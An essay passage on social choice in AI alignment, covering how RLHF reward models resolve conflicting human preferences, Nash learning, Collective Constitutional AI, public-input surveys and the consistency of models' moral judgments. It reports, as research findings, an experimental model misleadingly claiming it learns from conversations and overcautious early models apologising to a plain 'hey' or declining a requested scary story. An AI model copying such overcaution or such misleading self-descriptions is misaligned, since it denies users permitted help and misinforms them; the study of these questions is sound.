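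In the earlier population, 60 per cent of people rank the three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Share that the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

For every hundred people, both columns give A 120 wins, B 140 and C 40. To match these totals, the scores put B above A, so the assistant learns to give B even though a majority prefers A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues got this result when they gave simulated people the same pattern of preferences over colours. The model trained with RLHF almost always named the colour that 60 per cent of the simulated people ranked second. When they removed the colour that nobody ranked first, the model switched to the majority's favourite.

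Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and annotators who see every pair equally often. If annotators saw A and B together far more often than the other pairs, A would score highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that near-copies of an answer can change the winner.

The scores can also rank answers differently from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college, most of them from well-off families. Most users say they don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for poorer students, so RLHF teaches the assistant to leave it out. This spares most students a small inconvenience but does great harm to a few. If disagreement about each answer follows the same random pattern, the scores do rank answers by average utility. In general,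 though, no method that always gives the same scores for the same data can recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Average utility would not always be safer either, since it gives the most weight to people with extreme preferences.

Conflicts between standards have the same effect as conflicts between people. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty, and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

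| Training data | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with people about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model learned a compromise that nobody had specified. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a version that predicts a range of scores for each answer. When they judged answers by the bottom of that range, the harmful answer won in only 13.4 per cent of cases, and agreement about helpfulness fell only slightly, to 66.2 per cent. But this method works by making the model cautious wherever the standards conflict, so anyone who uses it is still choosing which standard should prevail.

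### When training follows the majority

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF does follow majorities if exactly one person judges each pair of answers. Every recorded comparison is then unanimous, so an answer's Borda count is the number of rivals it beat. If one answer beat all the others, it gets the highest score, and if the verdicts form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it. Developers usually pay for only one verdict on each comparison, and Xiao and colleagues think this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice.

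The "majority" in this result, however, is a single person. Suppose a developer draws a separate person at random from the 60/40 population to judge each of the three pairs. Answer A beats both rivals only if the judges of its two pairs both belong to the 60 per cent, which happens 36 per cent of the time. B beats both rivals 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, the verdicts form a cycle, although the population's majorities don't.

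The result also fails when the same comparisons recur. In the experiment with colours, each choice came from just one simulated person, but the same pairs came up repeatedly and the majority's favourite lost. Real answers seldom repeat word for word, but a reward model generalises from one prompt to similar ones, which may have a similar effect.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who collect several verdicts on each pair replace them with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores. The scores then rank answers by how many rivals each one beats, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the 60/40 population, A beats both rivals and gets the highest score. In a three-way cycle, each answer beats one rival, so all three tie.

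### Cycles among many answers

No reward model can agree with every majority when the majorities form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no cycles and no ties, some set of scores puts the majority's choice higher in every pair. The scores have to get the order right but don't have to match the percentages in the Bradley-Terry formula.

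Liu and colleagues also proved that, with at least three annotators, the chance of a cycle approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. With three answers, about 6 per cent of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. Since an assistant could give countless answers to a prompt, they conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences.

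That conclusion depends on how the annotators' rankings arise. Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator ranks all the answers without ties, and that the rankings are independent draws from a Luce model. This model gives every answer a weight and builds a ranking by picking answers one at a time, where the chance of picking each remaining answer is proportional to its weight. They also assume that the weights stay within fixed limits however many answers there are, so no answer can be arbitrarily worse than the rest.

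These assumptions leave out lasting differences between people, because every annotator draws from the same distribution. In a Luce model, the chance that a random person ranks one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of both weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a reward model can describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles come from sampling a limited number of annotators, and they disappear with enough annotators if the list of answers is fixed and the answers' weights differ.

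The theorem thus gives little indication of how often real disagreement produces cycles. Opinions that fit on a line produce no cycles, however many answers there are. But 100 answers contain 161,700 sets of three, and even if cycles were as rare as Song found in German polls about politicians (one in 881 sets), more than 180 of those sets would contain a cycle.

Such cycles may not matter if they involve only poor answers. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the votes, so an assistant could give the fourth. In the Luce model, such winners also become rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the chance of having a winner. But this result rests on the same assumptions as the one about cycles.

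### What a more detailed reward model can fix

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines what happens when a reward model detects more detail. Its main example fits the novelist's three replies. If a reward model detects only whether a reply gives a verdict, it must score the blunt and gentle verdicts equally, although two of the three people prefer the blunt one. If it also detects whether a reply is soft in tone, it can distinguish all three replies, but no scores fit the cycle of preferences among them.

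Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error has two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost comes from preferences that no single set of scores can fit. Distinguishing answers in more detail reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing conflicts that a cruder model would not represent. They found this pattern in ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, where the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

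A more detailed reward model that preserves every distinction in a simpler one can produce the same scores by ignoring the extra detail. Its best possible fit can't be worse, so developers have no reason here to keep their reward models crude. In the novelist's case, the best scores are equal with or without the extra detail, and the total error is the same. Where the total rose in the experiments, the fitting procedure is a likelier cause than the cycles. Agreement cost can also occur without a cycle. The Bradley-Terry formula fits the 60/40 population badly, even though that population has no cycle. But extra detail can't make people agree, so some error will remain however good the model is.

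Restricting the scores creates another problem. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) consider reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, for example by adding points for politeness and subtracting them for length. They show that Bradley-Terry fitting, and many methods like it, can then rank an answer below one that everybody likes less. It can also contradict majority preferences even when those form a consistent ranking. The same weights apply to every comparison, so improving the fit on some pairs can make it wrong on another.

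With unrestricted scores, the Borda count at least respects unanimous preferences. Many reward models fall between the two cases because they put a simple scoring layer on top of features learned by a language model. Ge and colleagues devised a different rule that respects both unanimity and consistent majorities. According to Dong and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) achieves this by giving some comparisons more weight in the usual fitting procedure. Neither method helps when the majorities form a cycle, because there is then no majority order to respect.

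### How much welfare the scores can lose

Following majorities can also serve people badly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by dividing the highest average utility a model could provide by the average utility the trained model provides. They call the worst case of this ratio a method's distortion.

Each user in the analysis has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by a number β, so a higher β makes their choices more reliable. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 per cent of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.1, they pick the better answer 62 per cent of the time. Caring ten times as much therefore has much less than ten times the effect on the data.

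Suppose a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Comparisons between A and any other answer then split almost evenly, yet A's average utility is 0.2 and each other answer's is 0.08. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can distinguish A from the others, however many users take part. Gölz and colleagues prove that for long lists of answers, no such method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or 2.5 here.

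RLHF can do worse. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, its distortion grows at least linearly in β when β is large, and at most quadratically. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially. The following example is structured like the paper's proof, again with β at 5.

| Answer | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | How often users choose it over Z |
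|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, Y gets a higher score than X because Y's few devoted supporters give it slightly more wins. If the original model also almost never produces Z, and the penalty prevents training from changing that, training can only shift the model towards X or Y. It shifts the model towards Y, whose average utility is less than a sixth of X's. Users would have chosen X over Y 71 per cent of the time, but the developer hardly ever asked them to compare the two.

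This failure requires comparisons between answers that the original model seldom produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can get when the comparisons match the model's own output. Their figures describe worst cases, so they don't measure the loss for a typical assistant.

### Replacing the score with a contest

Some researchers avoid these problems by dropping the single score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced Nash learning and tested it on text summaries. In this method, a neural network compares two answers and predicts how many people would prefer each. Because it never scores an answer on its own, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for a way of answering that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other. If two players both answer this way, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy,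 so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to paper, but one who plays each move a third of the time can't be beaten on average. Similarly, if the assistant always gives the novelist the same reply, two people out of three prefer another. If it gives each reply a third of the time, no alternative wins more than half its comparisons. Voting theorists call this mix a maximal lottery, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning produces it when there is no penalty for drifting. In their experiment, a model trained this way named each of the three colours about a third of the time.

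When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the maximal lottery gives the outputs different probabilities. In Mishra's cycle, where the majorities are 55, 75 and 70 per cent, it picks output 1 half the time, output 2 40 per cent of the time and output 3 10 per cent. A reward model would favour output 2, which wins the most comparisons overall, and rank output 1 last.

If one answer beats every other, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the 60/40 population it chooses A, whether or not C is on the list. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the maximal lottery is also the only rule involving chance that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions. Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning, with or without the penalty for drifting, has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee when each user makes one comparison.

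Liu and colleagues present this method as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when no answer beats all the others. If 51 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, the lottery gives that answer every time. Xiao and colleagues suggest that when 60 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, an assistant might instead give it 60 per cent of the time. That would represent the minority, but the assistant would often give an answer most people liked less.

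### Is an assistant that answers at random coherent?

Choosing at random can be coherent. Someone who values two answers equally can toss a coin, and Diamond's example of the kidney suggests that a coin toss can be fairer than a fixed choice. But the maximal lottery doesn't treat the novelist's three replies as equally good. Given only two of them, it always picks the blunt verdict over the gentle one, the gentle verdict over the refusal, and the refusal over the blunt verdict. No ranking, even one with ties, would produce these choices.

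An assistant that books a flat for Ana, Ben and Chloe would therefore still lose money. Each swap involves only two flats, so the lottery picks whichever one the majority prefers, and the assistant would accept all three swaps.

The assistant would do better by applying the lottery once, to whole plans. Everyone would rather keep the flat for nothing than pay $60 to get it back, so the lottery would never choose the plan that loses $60. But this brings back the problem of resolve, because the assistant would have to stick to its plan even when a majority wanted another swap.

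Random answers raise a further problem when an assistant gives reasons. It might tell one novelist that honesty requires a frank verdict, and tell another, with an equally bad manuscript, that machines shouldn't judge art. Each reply could be consistent on its own, but together they wouldn't amount to a view about what novelists are owed. If the first novelist asked again the next day, she might get the other answer. A developer could prevent this by picking one reply at random and using it for everyone, but that policy would be as arbitrary as the green that RLHF produced.

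## Constitutions written from public input

A written constitution is easier to examine than a reward model, which settles people's disagreements inside a network where none of them can inspect the result. People can read a constitution's principles, vote on them and object to the wording. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI, tried basing a constitution on public input and called the method Collective Constitutional AI. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. As far as they know, the experiment produced the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

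### Collecting statements and votes

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part, because pilots without this filter had attracted many off-topic submissions. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements.

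The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests the model couldn't carry out, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements. The average participant cast 34 votes, enough to cover about an eighth of them.

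Polis then placed the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who had voted alike close together, and a clustering program divided them into two opinion groups. Each statement received a score called group-aware consensus, which is the product of the groups' agreement rates:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group 1) × P(agree with s | group 2)

If everyone in a large group accepts a statement and everyone in a small group rejects it, the score is 1 × 0 = 0. The statement would have passed a simple majority vote. The scores in the experiment ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

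The number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution determined how much consensus was enough. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They hadn't adapted the training method to a different kind of list, and thought it more likely to work on one similar in length and density to the original. The resulting cutoff was 0.723. A statement accepted by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff.

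Such small differences mean little. Even if all the votes were on the 275 statements, each statement received only about 139 on average. If each group cast 70 votes on a statement, chance alone would typically shift a group's agreement rate by about four percentage points.

This procedure gives up completeness, because the constitution contains nothing about questions that fell below the cutoff, and independence, because people's votes on other statements determine the groups and so affect every score. In judgment aggregation, a group can accept such losses in return for consistency. Here the losses protect the smaller group and keep the list short, but they don't ensure consistency, because Huang and colleagues included each principle independently of the others and left any trade-offs to the model.

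### Turning statements into principles

Three researchers separately merged statements that seemed to express the same idea, then resolved their differences. They turned ten statements about bias and objectivity into four. They also combined a call for the AI to be kind, honest and helpful with one for it to be kind, honest and objective, producing "The AI should be kind, honest, objective and helpful". Nobody had voted on the combined statement. If 85 per cent of people accept each of two statements, as few as 70 per cent may accept both.

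The researchers merged statements partly so that an idea wouldn't count for more just because several people had submitted it. But Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier account of the experiment, says that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. The team debated the choice and wasn't sure it was right.

The researchers also reworded the statements to suit the training method. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone who accepts the first version may think that a reply can be respectful enough. Under the second, the more respectful of two replies is always preferred, however small the difference. Principles in this form can't strictly contradict one another, because each only ranks replies by a different standard, but they can still favour different replies.

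The finished constitution had 75 principles. About half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's version, but it put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

One of the researchers' own example statements put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The two opinion groups didn't agree on either statement, so neither met the threshold for inclusion. This kept an obvious contradiction out of the constitution, but the conflict remained. One of the 75 principles favours the reply that most encourages the common good, and another favours the reply that most respects human autonomy. These principles could conflict when a user asks for help avoiding a vaccination. The public hadn't agreed on which should come first, and the constitution doesn't rank them.

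### What training does when principles conflict

Huang and colleagues followed the training procedure in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced the method. That paper used 16 principles, but the model applied only one, drawn at random, each time it revised a reply. A later revision could therefore undo an earlier one if the two principles conflicted.

The program also drew a single principle for each comparison between two replies. The reward model received the replies and the verdict but not the principle behind it, so conflicting principles affect it the same way disagreeing annotators do.

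Suppose the training prompts include the novelist's request for an opinion of her manuscript. Under three of the public's principles, the replies might rank as follows.

| Principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| As truthful as possible | Blunt verdict | Gentle verdict | Refusal |
| Most courteous | Gentle verdict | Refusal | Blunt verdict |
| Least likely to judge and condemn users | Refusal | Gentle verdict | Blunt verdict |

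If the program draws these principles equally often, the gentle verdict wins two thirds of its comparisons with each of the others and gets the highest score. But the constitution contains at least three more principles about honesty and accuracy. If they rank the replies as the first principle does, the blunt verdict wins four of six comparisons against each rival and gets the highest score instead. The outcome depends on how many principles express each idea, so merging statements also affected how much each value counted.

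*Constitutional AI* reports that drawing from many principles made the reward model notably more robust than using one principle throughout. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) also drew one principle at random for each comparison. It suggests that averaging the verdicts reached under all the principles might produce better data, but doesn't test this because of the computation required. Averaging would remove the randomness but still give every principle the same weight, so it wouldn't settle which one should prevail.

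The public also had no say in how much weight harmlessness received relative to helpfulness. In this method, the constitution supplies the judgments about harmlessness, while human annotators judge helpfulness. Early versions of the experimental models responded to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses, so Anthropic reduced the weight of the harmlessness data until people found the balance better. That decision determined how strongly the public's principles affected the model, regardless of their consensus scores.

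### How the trained model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the participants' principles, and the Standard model used Anthropic's. They also compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size.

| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
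| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Elo scores summarise how often people prefer one model to another. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the difference in harmlessness as only just statistically significant, although Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

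The clearest improvement was in social bias. The BBQ test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question omits the information needed to answer it. The Public model showed less bias than the Standard model on all nine dimensions, including age, religion and disability, and less than Claude Instant 1.2 on six. The public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the large improvement on disability.

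However, the Public model's answers to opinion polls were less like Americans' answers than the Standard model's were. Its representativeness scores were two to three percentage points lower for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. That isn't necessarily a failure, since people can hold strong political views and still want an assistant that keeps out of politics.

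None of these tests measured how well the model followed its constitution, or whether its answers were consistent with one another. Anthropic also acknowledged that using the same training prompts for both models was "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

The researchers published some revealing exchanges, though they had written the prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model told one and the Public model declined. The public's constitution included one principle favouring the least scary response and another favouring the response most helpful to the user, but nobody had voted on what the assistant should do when a user wants to be scared.

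When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and added that it got smarter the more data it saw. The Standard model said that it couldn't learn or improve over time. Huang and colleagues point out that the Public model's answer fits a public principle about showing improvement. But the answer is misleading because the model doesn't learn from its conversations, so it fits badly with the principle about being as truthful as possible.

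The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) called the experiment a success. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) goes further, arguing that the Public model's "equivalent, or even superior, performance" points towards a more democratic kind of alignment. The results show that a developer can train a capable model on principles from the public, but they provide little evidence about whether those principles form a coherent set of values.

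### What a guarantee of consistency would require

Huang and colleagues didn't compare their cutoff with List and Pettit's supermajority bound. To guarantee that 95 accepted propositions are consistent, however closely they are linked, each needs the support of more than 94/95 of the group, or about 98.9 per cent. The experiment's cutoff score of 0.723 requires average support of only about 85 per cent if the two opinion groups are the same size.

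The 98.9 per cent figure is a worst case that applies only if all 95 ideas conflict together even though any 94 of them are compatible. Most conflicts involve far fewer ideas. Under List's sharper version of the bound, 85 per cent support is enough if no conflict requires more than six ideas.

Even this weaker guarantee assumes that everyone judges every proposition and has a consistent view of them all, but in the experiment, different people voted on different statements. Many conflicts also arise only when a user makes a particular request. A participant can consistently want an assistant to be helpful and not to be scary until somebody asks for a ghost story. She then has to decide which matters more, and a developer can't infer her answer from her support for the two general statements.

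### Asking about particular answers

OpenAI's 2025 survey asked about particular answers instead. Participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time with GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

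It is hard to know how much of the 80 per cent reflects agreement with the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. The rankings also don't show how participants would trade one principle off against another.

OpenAI's staff then decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. OwnYourAI, a company blog, reports that one change clarified when the model may write political content for a broad audience. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update* reports that OpenAI didn't adopt two other proposals that participants supported. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI feared could enable large-scale individual targeting. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until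 after more research and product development.

The reviewers had good reason to consider risks that didn't show up in single answers. A participant who thinks one tailored leaflet is harmless might object to millions of them. But OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so it couldn't tell whether they would have changed their minds. The reviewers adjusted the public's preferences to fit the company's other commitments, and in these two cases they left out something participants wanted.

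*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looked at the reasons behind the rankings. In the same survey, participants rated six suggested criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10, and some wrote their own. Cleaning the data left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

They released these in two versions. CoVal-full keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are compatible with one another, and in this case it keeps neither of those two.

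To test the two versions, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. CoVal-full put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking 75 per cent of the time, and CoVal-core 76 per cent, so removing the conflicts barely affected accuracy on these answers. On the four answers to each prompt in the original survey, CoVal-full matched the crowd's order 61 per cent of the time and CoVal-core 58 per cent.

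However, the test measures agreement with a combined ranking, so it can't show what people outside the majority lost. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the participants' dominant views. Both versions predicted an individual's choice between two answers only slightly more than 60 per cent of the time.

Even the fuller version depends on a choice of how to combine ratings. Its scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the person who wrote in a criterion rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts only twice as much as a written-in one with the same average. Hitzig and colleagues say there is "no single 'correct' way to aggregate preferences", and released the raw data partly so others could try different methods.

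### How much people agreed

Huang and colleagues conclude that participants largely agreed about how AI should behave, and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. Their data support the first claim. For the median statement on their measure of polarisation, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. A statement with the median consensus score of 0.70 fell below the cut, but it would still have about 84 per cent support in each group if both groups supported it equally.

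More than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut, so the finished constitution shows more agreement than the vote did. Some of the surviving principles are so general that few people would reject them. One favours the response with "the most good qualities", and others the most worthwhile or most acceptable one. People with opposite views about sexual content could all vote for an assistant whose replies are acceptable. Huang and colleagues recognise that people may accept a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

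OpenAI's survey is better evidence on this point because it used specific cases where the right behaviour was a matter of opinion. The 80 per cent figure suggests that agreement extends beyond vague principles. However, Hitzig and colleagues found that participants' criteria for many prompts were sometimes irreconcilable, for example on whether to take a stance or stay balanced. The two projects suggest that a developer could plausibly find broad support for much of an assistant's everyday behaviour. They give less reason to expect agreement on which value should take priority in a hard case.

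### Judging a constitution as a whole

In both projects, people responded to separate statements or answers. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people judge a whole constitution the way they judge its parts. The study used language models to produce two constitutions of ten principles each. The first contained principles inferred from people's choices between answers. The second also drew on people's written reasons for their choices and their general views about how AI should behave.

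When 51 people compared the complete constitutions, 40 preferred the second for governing AI in the United States, 10 preferred the first and one had no preference. More people also rated the second as coherent. But a separate group of 50 people, who rated the principles individually, gave the second constitution's principles slightly lower average ratings on every measure, although most of the differences were within the margin of error.

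One explanation is that people who see a whole list can notice what is missing. Participants often praised the second constitution for covering accuracy, safety or fairness, and one described the first as more concerned with style. A principle about clear writing may be excellent, but a list of ten principles about style would omit a great deal.

The ratings of individual principles may also have been too high to reveal a difference. People rated the principles' suitability for governing AI at about 4.4 out of 5 on average for both constitutions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that good principles combine into a bad constitution, but it gives developers a reason to ask people about the finished text, as Bell and colleagues recommend. In Collective Constitutional AI, people voted on statements, but Huang and colleagues describe no vote on the 75 principles as a set.

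### The missing rule for combining principles

Even a constitution that everyone approves as a whole may not determine what an assistant should do. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) examines lists of principles that language models inferred from three datasets of human preferences. The researchers kept each list fixed and varied how it was applied.

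In one method, a model read the whole list of principles and picked the better of two answers. In another, a model applied each principle separately, and the answer favoured by more principles won. A third method used only the applicable principle that had best predicted people's choices.

The first two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of comparisons. Agreement rose to 78 per cent after the researchers removed weak principles and rewrote vague ones. The same changes raised agreement between the first and third methods from 71 to 75 per cent, but the choice of method still changed the verdict in more than a fifth of cases.

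Models also differed in how they interpreted the same principle. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73 per cent of the time. When asked again, a single model gave the same judgement about 81 per cent of the time, so part of the disagreement between models came from inconsistency within each one. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with the system that applies it.

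Their principles came from models, not a public vote, so the exact figures may not carry over to the 2023 constitution. But that constitution also didn't rank its principles. Two developers could combine the same 75 principles differently and produce assistants that gave different answers, and both could truthfully say they had followed the public's text.

### Later uses of public input

Researchers have since used the public's constitution to evaluate other models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies that includes the raters' backgrounds. They drew by lottery a panel of 145 raters that matched the American population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They then compared models trained on the panel's preferences with models trained on all the raters'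 preferences.

Sana and colleagues judged the models against the 75 principles and combined the results in six ways, including the Borda count and the Copeland rule. The panel's models consistently came first. The choice of rule mattered less here than in Clifford and colleagues' study, perhaps because ranking a few models overall is easier than deciding each comparison between answers. The result suggests that choosing more representative raters can bring a model closer to principles the public has endorsed, but it doesn't resolve conflicts among those principles.

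Public input has had less influence on commercial models. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on both technologies, major developers have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way, and companies have no strong incentive to give up control. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

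*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a procedure for models that countries develop for themselves, on the grounds that a public project can claim democratic legitimacy that a company can't. Participants would draft a constitution, test it, criticise the results, revise the text and repeat. If the tests included cases like the scary story, they could decide which principle should prevail before the developer trained the final model. Each decision would constrain later ones, as the party's votes on tax and defence did, so participants would sometimes have to reopen a principle they had already approved.

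## How consistent the values of trained models are

Huang and colleagues didn't test the consistency of the model they trained on the public's constitution. Researchers have tested other models, usually by asking for many related judgments and checking whether they are consistent with each other.

### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was one of the most direct attempts to build a machine from pooled moral judgments. Its developers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of people's moral judgments, and it gave a short verdict on any action a user typed in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions.

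Delphi's verdicts matched people's about 90 per cent of the time, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. They could also change with the circumstances: ignoring a call from one's boss was bad, but justifiable during a meeting. However, agreement on single verdicts doesn't guarantee the same agreement across several connected ones. If the errors were independent, three verdicts would all match people's only 73 per cent of the time.

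Users soon found odd pairs of answers from Delphi. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Some principle might separate the two cases in each pair, so neither pair is strictly a contradiction. But Delphi gave only verdicts, so users couldn't tell whether such a principle existed.

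*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argued that Delphi's training data mixed moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi's answers included that it is bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. The paper also questioned whether anyone could say what would make a sample of situations representative. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi with standard morality questionnaires and found some inconsistencies, but its answers tended to mirror the principles of the demographic groups that had supplied the judgments. Some of Delphi's consistency may therefore have come from similarities among those people.

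### Whether moral choices form a ranking

Current models are far more capable than Delphi, but their moral choices still don't reliably form a ranking. In a November 2026 test described in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongful acts was morally worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety, so a full set contained 21 pairs. The six sets ranged from more to less severe, and each model saw every set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need to ask repeatedly.

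In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices formed a ranking without cycles. Random choices would do this in only about one set in 416, so the models' choices have some structure. But one act was often only slightly more probable than the other. When Wasson and colleagues required a probability of at least 90 per cent for every choice, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad. If the pairs follow a fixed list of principles, a habit of picking whichever act comes first could produce a ranking by itself, and swapping the acts would reverse it.

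Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, as many researchers do. Four of the five models then had a ranking without cycles, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. These average rankings matched none of the rankings in the individual sets, so the averaging itself may have created the order.

| | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C | Result |
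|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | Cycle in the opposite direction |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | Ranking: A, B, C |

Averaging the two cyclic sets of preferences here produces a consistent ranking, whereas majority voting turned the consistent rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe into a cycle. But a user who asks a question in one wording gets an answer from one of the two sets, never from the average.

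The models in this test answered at once, without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make their choices more orderly.

### Fitting a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and made the models choose the one they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and combined the answers.

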